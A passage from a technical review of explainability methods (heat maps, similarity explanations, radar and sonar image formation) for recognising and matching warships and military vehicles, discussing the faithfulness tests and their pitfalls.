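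Karus and colleagues scored maps only for images that the classifier had labelled correctly. On the Jane's data, this leaves out roughly a third of the test images, the ones where an operator would most need a good map. They also chose the mask settings for RISE and the sliding window by minimising the deletion score on a single picture, the Kulmbach ship in the deletion example, so that ship's excellent score is a best case.

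The 99.7% also needs caution because Karus and colleagues divided the images between training and test sets at random. They considered keeping each photographer's pictures in one set but decided against it, so one photographer's pictures of the same ship in the same berth could appear in both. Each class has pictures by 37 photographers on average, but one class has only four. The researchers did select images within each class to be as different as possible. The accuracy of their baseline classifiers then fell significantly, which suggests that near-duplicates had made the task easier, and some overlap probably remains.

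The dataset also has no views from directly ahead, astern or above, so the classifier would not have been trained on images of a ship heading straight for a periscope, as the whaler was.

### Black patches that no camera produces

Deleting pixels can leave a ship with a ragged black hole in its superstructure, which is unlike anything in ordinary training data. The class probability may then fall because the evidence has gone, or only because the image no longer resembles the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues were aware of this problem and start the insertion test from a blurred image, since a classifier might label an oval piece of picture on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they kept the constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

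*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 15 kinds of heat map on over 2,000 images. It repeats the deletion test with different ways of filling the removed pixels, including zeros, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changes considerably depending on the filling used.

They prove that this happens even with the simplest possible model, which multiplies each pixel value x_i by a fixed weight w_i and adds up the results. If the test sets a pixel to zero, the score loses w_i · x_i, so the best map ranks pixels by weight times value, as RISE and several other methods do. If the test adds random noise instead, the change in the score depends only on the weights, so the best map is the plain gradient. A dark pixel with a large weight would rank near the bottom of the first map and near the top of the second, though both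 maps describe the model correctly.

This weakens the evidence for RISE's lead over Grad-CAM on the warships. RISE makes its maps by blacking out parts of the image, and the standard deletion test also blacks out parts to score them, so some of the lead may come from this similarity. Karus and colleagues filled the deleted parts in only one way, which means their scores can't show how much.

Insertion rankings were steadier in Picard and colleagues' experiments because the test begins with an image far from anything in the training data, and methods do well if they get the classifier out of that state quickly. This is worrying, since about 80% of the insertion score came from such unnatural images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from fairly natural ones. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already preferred deletion for this reason. It also found that insertion favours spread-out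 maps, a bias that would also help RISE.

Three papers offer partial remedies. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred fillings. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses heavy blurring for both tests to keep the images closer to natural ones. Picard and colleagues generate a filling image for each network that leaves the network's last internal features at zero. They report a better compromise between removing information and keeping the image natural.

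### One radar dome

In Military MARVEL, the Kulmbach and Hameln classes differ only in the radar on the superstructure. Only Kulmbach ships have a spherical dome there. Both classes have a diagonal line on the hull.

For a correctly labelled Kulmbach ship, the maps from RISE and the sliding window centre on the dome, while those from Grad-CAM and the attention methods spread over the whole vessel and some of the background. An operator who knows the two classes would learn something from the maps centred on the dome but very little from the others.

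Karus and colleagues also mapped the "Hameln" score for a Kulmbach ship. The diagonal line is warm and the dome is a cold blue spot. RISE shows the dome as cold because masks that leave it visible lower the "Hameln" score, which puts its pixels below average. Ordinary Grad-CAM would set such a region to zero, so it would look the same as the sky.

A correct "Hameln" label is harder to explain because the ship's distinguishing feature is the absence of a dome on top of the superstructure. RISE can cover that spot but can't add a dome, so the "Hameln" score may hardly change. The map would then highlight features such as the hull line, which both classes share. It could pass a deletion test and still leave out the reason for choosing "Hameln" over "Kulmbach". Testing that reason would require painting a dome into the image and checking whether the label changed.

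Karus and colleagues also show a Kulmbach ship that the classifier labelled "Hameln". In the map for "Hameln", the hull line matters most and the dome matters less. This looks plausible because Hameln ships do have the line. Only an operator who already knew to look for a dome would notice the mistake, and that operator would probably have noticed it without a map.

The researchers suggest that the network failed to detect the dome. Their own map for "Kulmbach" makes this doubtful, because the dome is warm in it. The network may have registered the dome but given it too little weight. The difference matters in practice, since a closer view might cure a failure to detect the dome, while a wrong weighting probably needs more training. (Their image-matching system got the same ship right.)

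Part of the trouble is that each map compares regions for only one class, while the label depends on the difference between two classes. Engineers could use that difference as the score, which in RISE amounts to subtracting one map from the other. The hull line would then largely cancel out, and the dome would remain if the network had responded to it. A warm dome would still show only where the evidence was, not whether the network responded to the round shape, the brightness or the height above the deck.

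All of this evidence comes from a few photographs. Nobody has counted how often the heat maps of misclassified warships highlight the feature that should have determined the class.

### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the maps before and after.

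Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which produces detailed maps by discarding negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. On a picture of a bird, two methods that multiply the gradient by the image still showed the bird's outline after many layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original map.

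In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. They also showed that a simple edge detector, which involves no training, produces similar pictures. A warship against a plain sky has strong edges, so a map that traces them would look convincing whatever the classifier had learned.

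Two replies appeared in 2021. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the outcome depends on the task. It builds images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, and compares the maps of networks trained on different objects. In this test, Guided Backpropagation highlights the right object and passes, as does the plain gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* finds that results also depend on how the random weights are drawn, but it agrees that methods which leave the gradients unaltered respond to the randomisation.

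These replies make it harder to condemn a method for failing one such test, but they don't make a pass more valuable. A map can change completely with the weights and still misrepresent what the network uses. RISE should pass almost automatically, because its maps depend only on the network's outputs, yet those maps can still be noisy. The test is most useful for rejecting a method before anyone installs it. It is also easy enough to repeat for new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer built to give patch-by-patch explanations and found that the maps changed strongly.

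### Newer methods

Much of the older evidence about heat maps comes from convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 heat-map methods to eight networks, seven of them transformers of various designs, using 1,000 images of everyday objects. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the hottest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.35, where 1 means the same order on every network and 0 means no relation.

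Grad-CAM put its hottest pixel in the box for 98% of images on the convolutional network, but for only 55% on one of the transformers, where a random point would land in the box 61% of the time. Scoring by boxes also made the successful results look better than they were. None of the six methods tested placed more than 60% of its heat inside the object's exact outline on any network.

Their results for RISE are mixed on a standard vision transformer, the design closest to the one in the warship study. Small disturbances of the image changed RISE's maps far less than Grad-CAM's, but RISE's hottest pixel was in the box for only 73% of images, compared with 93% for Grad-CAM. One common measure of faithfulness covers random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the score matches their heat. With the standard settings, its results were close to zero for all 13 methods, so it did not help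 in choosing between the two.

One line of work tries to give the heat an exact meaning. In layer-wise relevance propagation, the software starts with the class score and divides it among the values in the layer below, then the next layer, down to the pixels. At every layer the shares must add up to the original score:

Σ_j R_j = class score

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extend this rule to many newer transformers by breaking them down into four basic operations. They found that older versions, applied to these networks, could lose the whole score on the way back to the input or inflate it several times, yet the hottest pixel in the maps was still on the object. A map can therefore look right even when it does not correctly explain the score.

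Researchers have not settled why Grad-CAM fails on some transformers. *HiLRP* attributes the failure to the lack of a final feature map in those networks. The benchmark, by several of the same researchers, reports that the feature map exists but is too flat to locate the object.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce heat maps that stay stable when the image moves slightly. Rotating an image by five degrees and shifting it by a few pixels noticeably changed the maps from two recent transformer methods. A swell would move the view from a small boat more than that. The paper's method computes maps for many slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates each map back and averages them, which removes most of what doesn't move with the object. But averaging could also make an unsteady classifier look steadier than it is.

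*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) keeps the evidence against a class, which Grad-CAM discards, and shows it in the same map as the evidence for the class. This would suit the case of the dome on a ship labelled "Hameln". The faithfulness score compares the effect of removing the coolest patches first with that of removing the hottest first. On a large collection of everyday photographs, the method scored 0.38 and attention rollout scored 0.27. The test blacks out the patches, so the objection to unnatural images applies here too.

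Another choice is whether to map the pixels that affect the score or only a set that is enough to produce it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for a sufficient set. If a picture contains several objects of the same class, a map of the pixels that affect the score highlights all of the objects, while a sufficient set can leave some out. An operator who used a sufficient set to count the ships in a harbour could therefore undercount them.

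Object detectors need a different score, because they output a set of boxes rather than one label for the whole image. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapts RISE by comparing the detection being explained with the detections in each masked image, and gives more weight to masks that produce a closer match. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied the randomisation tests to detectors.

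In a system that detects objects and then classifies them, a heat map for the classifier covers only the image chip. It can't show that something outside the chip led the detector to draw a box around a breaking wave. If the detector misses a vessel, there is no box for the operator to click on for an explanation.

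## Explaining a match between two images

A match involves two images, so explaining it takes more than the single-image heat map used for a class label. The operator needs to see which parts of the new image resemble which parts of the stored one, and to judge whether the resemblance supports what the system reports.

### Same type, same individual, same place

A match can mean that two images show the same type of object, the same individual object or the same place, and different evidence would refute each of these claims.

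A match on ship type is wrong if the new image shows a feature that ships of that type don't have. For example, a spherical radar dome rules out the Hameln class. Differences in flag, hull number or paint don't rule out a match, because these vary among ships of the same type.

A match to an individual ship is wrong if the two images differ in ways that can't be explained by changes to one ship between the two dates. Length is a much better test of this than paint. A reliable sighting of the ship in the stored image somewhere else when the new image was taken also rules out the match. Even complete agreement in type can't confirm that the images show the same ship, as with the two tankers off Port Said.

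Matching two images of a place depends on fixed structures. The ship at the quay may have changed, but the quay, the sheds and the hills behind them should still be in the same positions relative to one another. Fixed structures can still mislead where a layout repeats. Lindenberger, Sarlin and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGlue*, collected pairs of photographs that look alike but have no part of the scene in common. In one pair, the cameras were on different floors of the same building, 0.4 metres apart horizontally and 7.6 metres apart vertically. Rows of identical piers or fuel tanks could presumably cause false matches in the same way.

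Accuracy figures also depend on what the researchers counted as a match. Wang and colleagues counted a search in their satellite system as correct only if the first result showed the same ship. Karus and colleagues, who also built an image-matching system for warships, accepted any ship of the right class. Their system was right for 99.6% of the Military MARVEL images, but that figure doesn't show whether it could tell one Kulmbach-class ship from another.

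### Cosine similarity

Most matching systems compare embeddings by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / ( |a| |b| )

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a as an arrow. The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the arrows. For the embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so ranking by cosine gives the same order as ranking by distance.

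A cosine of 0.96 doesn't mean a 96% chance that the match is right. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) gives an example using recordings of ship noise instead of images. In one collection, two recordings of the same vessel had a cosine of 0.80, and the most similar wrong vessel had 0.68. In another collection, the paper's network returned wrong vessels with cosines between 0.80 and 0.92. A threshold of 0.75 would have accepted only the correct vessel in the first example, but all of those wrong vessels in the second.

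The score also has no meaning for one image alone. Suppose a ship has a radar dome and a diagonal line on the hull. It may score highly against another domed ship because of the dome, and still score fairly well against a ship that has only the line because of the line. A map of the new image is therefore incomplete unless the operator can also see the stored image and which parts of it produced the score.

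### Covering part of one image

The simplest method covers part of the stored image and measures how much less similar the two images become. Dong, Collins and Hoogs (2019), in *Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, call the result a similarity-based saliency map (SBSM). They slide a square block across the retrieved image and calculate, for each position i of the block:

K_i = max( D(Q, A ⊙ m_i) − D(Q, A), 0 )

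Q is the query image, A is the retrieved image, m_i is the mask that blacks out block i, and D is the distance between the two embeddings. The heat at a pixel is the average of K_i over all blocks that covered it.

Suppose the two images are 0.40 apart. If covering the radar dome raises the distance to 0.65, the dome gets a heat of 0.25. If covering a crane on the quay lowers the distance to 0.35, the crane gets a heat of zero because the formula discards negative values, so the operator would not see that the crane counted against the match. The method also masks only the retrieved image. Engineers can swap the two images to get a second map, but the two maps don't show which regions matched each other.

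Covering one region at a time can miss redundant evidence. If a ship's dome and its unusual funnel are each enough to keep the similarity high, covering either one changes little, and both look unimportant. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) addresses this problem in networks that compare pictures with captions by also scoring how pairs of parts act together. In one example, its method removed two smiling faces from the picture and the word "restaurant" from the caption, and the similarity fell below average. With a simpler method, which left "restaurant" in, the similarity stayed near the average.

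Dong and colleagues tested their maps with paid online workers, who searched a photo collection for an object by marking results as relevant or not. The maps improved the results for six of the 12 objects and made them worse for most of the others. For broccoli, the share of correct images in the top 50 rose from 36% to 52% with maps and to 44% without them. The researchers suspect that in the unsuccessful searches the maps often highlighted the background, so workers rejected images that contained the object. With only three workers per object in each condition, the trial is too small to show whether the maps help.

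Karus and colleagues tested SBSM on warships, together with two methods, Sim-CAM and Sim-Score, that work from the network's internal values. They used the deletion and insertion tests, with cosine similarity in place of the class probability.

| Method | Deletion, MARVEL (low is good) | Insertion, MARVEL (high is good) | Deletion, Jane's | Insertion, Jane's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSM, random masks | 0.326 | 0.885 | 0.334 | 0.765 |
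| SBSM, sliding block | 0.361 | 0.879 | 0.445 | 0.698 |
| Sim-CAM | 0.344 | 0.868 | 0.423 | 0.695 |
| Sim-Score | 0.513 | 0.746 | 0.497 | 0.630 |

SBSM with random masks has the best score in every column, but its lead over Sim-CAM on Military MARVEL is very small. The maps differ much more than the scores do. For a correctly matched Kulmbach ship, the SBSM maps centre on the dome, while the Sim-CAM and Sim-Score maps cover the whole vessel and some of the background. Karus and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores and the visible quality of the maps.

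They suspect that cosine similarity is a poor measure of confidence for these tests. Softmax can turn a moderate drop in a logit into a probability close to zero. Cosine similarity has no such step, so a largely blacked-out ship may still be fairly similar to another ship. That would explain why the best deletion score is 0.326 for retrieval and 0.035 for the classifier. It also makes the retrieval scores a weak basis for choosing a method. The maps that look better may not be more faithful either.

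### Adding a class to the gallery

Matching against a gallery has a practical advantage over classification because engineers can add a new type of ship by storing a few images of it, without retraining the network. If the gallery had included images of whaling boats, the submarine's software could at least have returned the right type, which its classifier could not.

This flexibility comes with lower accuracy. On Military MARVEL, the best matching system was almost as accurate as the best classifier (99.6% against 99.7%), but on the Jane's images it reached only 55.4% against 65.8%. Karus and colleagues also used the same classes for training and testing, so they didn't measure how well the system recognises a class that engineers add later.

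Matching can also provide a check on the classifier. When the classifier labelled a Kulmbach ship "Hameln", the three most similar gallery images all showed Kulmbach ships, and the maps highlighted the dome. An operator who saw both results would have known that something was wrong, and could have worked out the correct class by looking for the dome in the photographs.

### Splitting the score into pairs of regions

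Many networks produce an embedding by averaging the cells of their last feature map. The cosine then splits exactly into contributions from pairs of cells, one from each image, as Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, show:

cos = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j

Here a_i is the list of feature values in cell i of the query image, and b_j is the list in cell j of the retrieved image. Z is the product of the two images' cell counts and the lengths of their two embeddings.

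In a simple example, two images have two cells each, one for the superstructure and one for the hull. Each cell has two values, the first for round shapes and the second for straight lines.

| | Retrieved superstructure (3, 1) | Retrieved hull (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Query superstructure (4, 0)** | 0.48 | 0 |
| **Query hull (0, 3)** | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The averages are (2, 1.5) and (1.5, 2), both of length 2.5, so Z is 2 × 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 25. The two superstructures contribute (4 × 3 + 0 × 1) / 25 = 0.48. All four contributions add up to 0.96, which is the cosine similarity of the two averages.

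A single map of the retrieved image would give its superstructure 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60 and its hull 0.36. It would not show that a fifth of the superstructure's heat came from lines on the other ship's hull. An operator would probably accept a dome as a match for a dome but not a hull line as a match for a railing. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar problem with two photographs of a face. The overall map of one photograph highlighted only the eyes, although its mouth also matched the mouth in the other.

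The split is exact only for the last step of the calculation. By that step, each cell contains information from a wide area around it, so the "superstructure" cell may partly describe the hull. If more layers follow the average, the formula needs extra terms or approximations. If a vision transformer uses its extra token as the embedding, there is no average to split.

A similarity score may also have too many contributions to explain briefly. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, examined 1,000 pairs of face photographs, each pair showing the same person. On average, the ten most important features accounted for less than 30% of the similarity. In such cases, a picture showing only the strongest few links would leave out most of the score.

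*Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning* (2025) includes all the features. It weights each feature map by its contribution to the cosine similarity between the two images, then sums the maps, much as Grad-CAM does for a class score. This gives a readable map of each image but doesn't show which parts of one image match which parts of the other.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children uses TraffickCam to search about three million hotel photographs for the room where someone photographed a trafficking victim. To explain its matches, Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (*TraffickCam*, 2019) gave regions with similar features the same colour in both images. For one high-scoring pair from different hotels, the colours showed that the network had matched similar headboards, but had also matched the bed linen in one room with the carpet in the other.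 An investigator can see that matching linen with carpet is a mistake without knowing how neural networks work.

The same paper warns of the opposite error, in which an investigator rejects the right hotel because the system displays a view where the matching features are hard to see. A vessel-matching system could similarly find the right ship but show its port side beside a new image of its starboard side. Displaying the stored photograph with the closest viewing angle would help, even if another photograph scored slightly higher.

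### Lines between matching points

In an older approach, software finds distinctive points in each image, such as corners and spots, and describes the texture around each one with a list of numbers. It pairs points with similar descriptions and draws a line between them. It then checks whether a single change of position, scale and angle would move most of the paired points in the first image onto their matches in the second.

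For example, the software might measure positions along a ship's waterline in pixels and pair points at 10, 40 and 60 in the first image with points at 25, 85 and 125 in the second. Doubling each position and adding 5 fits all three pairs. The software would reject a proposed pair of 50 and 30, because the rule pairs 50 with 105.

An operator can check such lines by eye, since both ends should lie on the same part of the ship. But consistent lines don't prove that the images show the same object. Lindenberger and colleagues point out that modern point matchers learn only from image pairs that overlap, so they match points with high confidence even on different buildings or on opposite sides of a symmetrical one. Their network also estimates whether the two images show the same scene, and stops early if they don't.

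Zolotarev, Algasov and colleagues (2026), in *HotSpotter to HardSpotter*, ask how many matching points two different individuals would share by chance. They work with photographs of animals, where the problem is much like that of telling ships of one class apart. From unlabelled photographs of the species, they estimate how similar unrelated points tend to be, and set the threshold so that two different animals share about one match. The score of a pair of images is then

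score = Σ max( c_i − u_i, 0 )

where c_i is the similarity of point i to its best partner and u_i is the threshold for that point. Plain fur needs a higher threshold than a rare marking because it has more lookalikes. Only pairs from about the same part of the body count.

Each term in this score is a pair of points that the software can join with a line across the two photographs, so the lines show exactly what the score consists of. A heat map computed afterwards for a neural network is not guaranteed to show what produced the network's score. The method ranked the right animal first for 84.5% of queries on average over 29 collections, compared with 80.1% for a network trained on labelled individuals. It did less well on faces (71.9%), where identity depends more on overall shape than on distinct marks.

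The researchers also tried the usual geometric check in place of the body-part test. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.4% on seals, whose bodies bend, but rose from 67.4% to 68.4% on whale sharks, which have patterns of fine spots. Ships don't bend, so the geometric check should work better on them than on seals, at least when the viewing angles are similar.

In *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability*, Shrack, Haucke and colleagues (2025) draw similar lines for a neural network that was not designed to produce them. Their method, PAIR-X, pairs cells from one of the network's middle layers that are each other's closest match. It then uses layer-wise relevance propagation to keep the pairs that contributed most to the cosine, and traces them back to the pixels.

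Shrack and colleagues compared right and wrong matches that had the same similarity score, using 34 image collections of animals and one of buildings. In most collections, the lines were more geometrically consistent for the right matches, so they contained information that the score did not. The researchers treat this consistency as a measure of how plausible a picture would look to a person. They didn't test whether people make better decisions with the pictures.

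PAIR-X worked best on animals with distinctive patterns, such as giraffes. For two dogs of the same breed, it matched eyes with eyes and noses with noses, which made wrong matches look convincing. It also did worse as poses differed more. Three giraffe experts preferred it to a Grad-CAM variant but disagreed on whether it was better than traditional point matching. An explanation with ten matches took four seconds on a data-centre processor, which might be acceptable for an analyst but slow on a small drone.

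### A drone looking for one boat

*Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (Barisic Kulas, Petric and Bogdan, 2025) describes a drone that searches for a particular boat using two photographs of it. The researchers built the system for a 2023 competition in Abu Dhabi, where the drone had to search about ten square kilometres of sea without satellite navigation. Before the flight, software cuts the boat out of both photographs, finds distinctive points on it and makes a histogram, a chart of how often each hue occurs.

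During the flight, a neural network detects every boat in view. The software then takes these steps for each one:

1. It removes blue pixels, which are probably sea, and white pixels, whose hue is unreliable. If too little of the boat remains, it drops the detection.
2. It matches points on the boat with points in the two photographs and calculates the percentage that match.
3. It measures how far the boat's hue histogram is from those of the photographs and keeps the larger of the two distances.
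4. It reports a target if the colours are very close, or a possible target if the colours are less close but enough points match.

A human operator receives the video and confirms or rejects the result before the drone moves in.

The operator can check most of these steps directly. The cut-out shows whether the software has removed part of the boat along with the sea. The operator can also follow the lines between points and compare two histograms side by side. The thresholds are harder to check, because one example can't show whether they are set correctly, but the operator can see how narrowly a boat met them. Sending the lines and histograms with the video would take little extra bandwidth.

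On one set of images, 99.57% of the system's reported targets were correct, but it found the target in only 53.97% of the cases where it should have. On a second set, both figures were 99.68%. A neural network trained on many images of the target did worse on both sets, finding it in just 11.68% of cases on the first. The researchers attribute failures to distance, which leaves too few pixels for point matching. But the boats took up more of the image on average in the first set, so distance may not fully explain the difference between the sets.

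These tests also involved only one or two other boats. The same system might report far more wrong targets in a busy harbour because it would compare many more boats with the photographs.

Software can also read a name painted on a ship's hull. Geers, Willems and colleagues (2024), in *Maritime surveillance using unmanned vehicles*, combine image embeddings with text read from the ship and check both against a database of known vessels. They report that this makes identification much more accurate and robust. A name is the easiest evidence for an operator to check, because they can zoom in and read it. But a name is also easy to paint over, and small boats may not have one.

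### The size of the gallery

A low error rate per comparison can still produce many false matches, because the software compares each new image with the whole gallery. If the gallery holds 2,000 vessels and the system wrongly accepts 0.1% of comparisons between different ships, each query produces about two false matches.

Suppose also that the vessel is in the gallery half the time, and that the system finds it in 95% of those cases. Each query then produces 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 correct matches on average, so the share of returned matches that are right is

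0.475 / (0.475 + 2) ≈ 19%

This is the same effect as with rare military vessels among many civilian ones, but here the size of the gallery causes it. In the table, the gallery size or the false-match rate changes and the other assumptions stay the same.

| Vessels in gallery | False matches per comparison | False matches per query | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 70% |
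| 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 19% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 70% |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 2% |

Returning only the best match would reduce the number of wrong results but not eliminate them. If the vessel isn't among the 2,000 stored ships, the chance that at least one of them passes the threshold is still 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, assuming the comparisons are independent. When that happens, the operator would see a single high-scoring match to the wrong ship.

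Narrowing the search helps as much as a better network. If the ship's length and the area of the sighting reduce 2,000 candidates to 200, the share of correct matches rises from 19% to 70%, provided the list includes the true vessel as often as before. The operator should therefore see how many vessels the software searched and how it chose them.

Zolotarev and colleagues use a threshold that depends on the gallery. Their system accepts the best match only if its score stands out so far from the scores of other individuals that chance would produce it at most once in N queries, where N is the number of images in the gallery. With their galleries of 720 to 6,932 images, the system should therefore wrongly accept well under 1% of animals that are not in the gallery. In tests on seven collections, it wrongly accepted 9% of them on average. Some of these errors came from mislabelled gallery images,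 but the higher error rate is a good reason to test such thresholds on vessels known to be missing from the gallery. The system correctly identified 87.9% of the animals that were in the gallery, compared with 94.3% when it accepted every best match.

### Sister ships, new paint and old photographs

Ships built to the same design are the hardest case. *A decision support system for ship identification* describes a 2005 silhouette matcher that compared 50 images of warships with 1,129 stored vessels and left the final choice to the operator. In two of the published examples, the correct ship was not ranked first, but every ship above it belonged to the same class. The paper describes these results as optimal. That is reasonable for identifying a ship's type, but the rankings would have misled an operator tracking one particular ship.

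All three kinds of explanation would make a mistaken match between sister ships look convincing. An SBSM would highlight the shared superstructure, the region pairs would link dome to dome, and the lines would agree with one another. Each could describe the score accurately even though the match was wrong. The operator needs a list of differences, such as an extra antenna or a dent in the bow, but SBSM leaves out any region that lowers the similarity. Zhu and colleagues' decomposition produces negative values, but their maps show only the positive ones.

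Another option is to show the best match beside the second-best and highlight the features that favour one over the other. If there are none, the system should report the class and leave the individual unidentified.

A summary of a match also has to preserve small differences. *VerLM* (2026) explains face comparisons by listing matching and differing features in words. In one example, the text mentions a small mole in only one of two photographs and describes it as insignificant. A detail that small might be the only evidence distinguishing two sister ships.

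New paint causes the opposite error, a missed match. The Abu Dhabi drone would reject a repainted target if the hues differed too much, even if every point on the hull matched. Designers can give less weight to features that change easily. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026), a model that handles both images and text re-orders candidate matches, with instructions to rely on body shape and build before clothing. A system for matching ships could similarly rely on hull shape and the positions of masts and funnels before colour.

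Deliberate disguise is harder to deal with, because an adversary can alter any visible feature. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) argues that checking a possibly disguised vessel requires evidence other than its appearance. The identity signals ships broadcast are a poor substitute, because crews enter the name and type by hand and can falsify them or send nothing. Movement is harder to fake if the disguised boat can't manoeuvre like the one it imitates. A better map of the same photograph wouldn't help, since the disguise affects the map too.

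An operator needs to know the date of the stored photograph to judge what a difference between the two images means. If the photograph is six years old and the new image shows an extra radar, the ship may have had a refit or may be a different ship. If the photograph is from last week, a refit is unlikely.

Very recent references can also be misleading. In the study of ship noise, many recordings of the same vessel were made minutes apart during one docking, and part of the network's apparent skill came from the site and equipment they shared. Photographs of a ship taken on the same day at the same berth could similarly score high partly because of their shared surroundings. Lines or region pairs connecting the quay in one picture to the quay in the other would reveal this. PAIR-X showed such background connections in some photographs of birds where the background had contributed to the match.

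## Explaining radar and sonar results

A heat map of a photograph helps because a person can recognise what it highlights, as the submarine officer recognised the harpoon. On a radar or sonar image, the highlighted region may be a bright dot a few pixels across. The operator can't tell what the dot means without knowing how the sensor produced it.

### How the image forms

Radar sends out microwave pulses and sonar sends out sound. The time an echo takes to return gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Separating two objects at the same distance is harder because it needs a narrow beam. The beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the length of the antenna or receiver. *Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Sonar* (Hansen, 2011) describes a sonar with a wavelength of 1.5 centimetres and a receiver 1.2 metres long. On its own, this receiver would have a beam 0.0125 radians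 wide, or 2.5 metres at a range of 200 metres, so a mine and a rock beside it would merge.

A synthetic aperture gets round this limit. The sensor sends pulses from many positions along its track, and software combines the recordings as if one very long antenna had made them. For each point in the image, the software calculates when the echo should have arrived in recording n:

t_n = (distance out + distance back) / c

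Here c is the speed of sound or light. The software takes each recording's value at that moment and adds the values up. If something at that point reflected the pulses, the waves are in step and reinforce one another. Otherwise they mostly cancel.

A distant point stays in the beam for longer as the sensor passes, so the software can use more of the track. With receiver elements of length d and a wavelength λ, the usable track at range R is λR/d, and the finest detail along the track is

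λR / (2 × λR/d) = d/2

In principle, distant objects are as sharp as near ones because range cancels out of the resolution. Hansen's sonar combined pulses from about 90 metres of track to keep a resolution of about 3 centimetres at 325 metres. Radar works in the same way, but sonar is harder to focus because the software needs the vehicle's position to within a fraction of a wavelength, without satellite navigation, and the speed of sound can vary by up to 2% along the path.

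### Bright points, shadows and speckle

Brightness in these images shows how much energy came back to the sensor. A flat plate that faces away reflects the pulse elsewhere and looks dark. A corner returns a strong echo over a wide range of angles, as Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*. A tank therefore appears as a cluster of bright points, and the pattern changes when the tank turns. The tank also blocks the pulse, which leaves a dark shadow behind it.

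The grainy texture over the whole image is called speckle. Each pixel is the sum of echoes from many small reflectors. If two equal stones return echoes in step, the amplitude doubles. If one stone is a quarter of a wavelength farther away, its echo travels half a wavelength more and the two cancel. A quarter of a wavelength is less than 4 millimetres for Hansen's sonar, so an even bed of gravel produces bright and dark pixels more or less at random.

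Hansen gives the example of two steel drums on the seabed to show what a trained eye can learn from such an image. In the sonar image of one drum, the far end was visible and the shadow was partly filled in, which suggested that sound was passing through the drum. The other drum had a deeper shadow. Photographs showed that the first drum was badly damaged and full of holes, while the second looked more intact.

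Belloni and colleagues write that an untrained person can't tell targets apart in radar images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists speckle, geometric distortion and complex scattering among the reasons the images are hard to interpret. El-Mihoub, El Gadi and colleagues (2024) argue that drawing a box around an object in a sonar image explains the result only if the viewer can recognise the object by eye. They found that cleaning up raw sonar images could improve detection as well as give users something recognisable, although other researchers argue that such processing discards information.

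*SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) presents nine kinds of heat map for a radar image of an M35 cargo truck. All nine highlighted the same bright dot, but the researchers could say only that it seemed to correspond to the tip of the vehicle. The heat maps would show an operator where the evidence was, but not whether it came from a bumper, a winch or a chance alignment of surfaces.

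### Vehicle, shadow and background

Most radar recognition research uses the MSTAR dataset, which US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. Its standard test has ten types of vehicle, including tanks, personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Networks train on images taken at a depression angle (the radar beam's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and are tested on images taken at 15°. Modern networks reach about 99% accuracy.

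Each radar image contains a vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground, which engineers call clutter. Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole images, then blacked out one or two of these regions in the test images.

| Visible regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and background | 98% |
| Vehicle and background | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and background | 27% |
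| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Background only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the background reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The network correctly identified the BTR70 personnel carrier 70% of the time from the background alone and 6% of the time from the vehicle alone. It correctly identified the ZIL truck 97% of the time from the background alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may choose the truck when it is uncertain.

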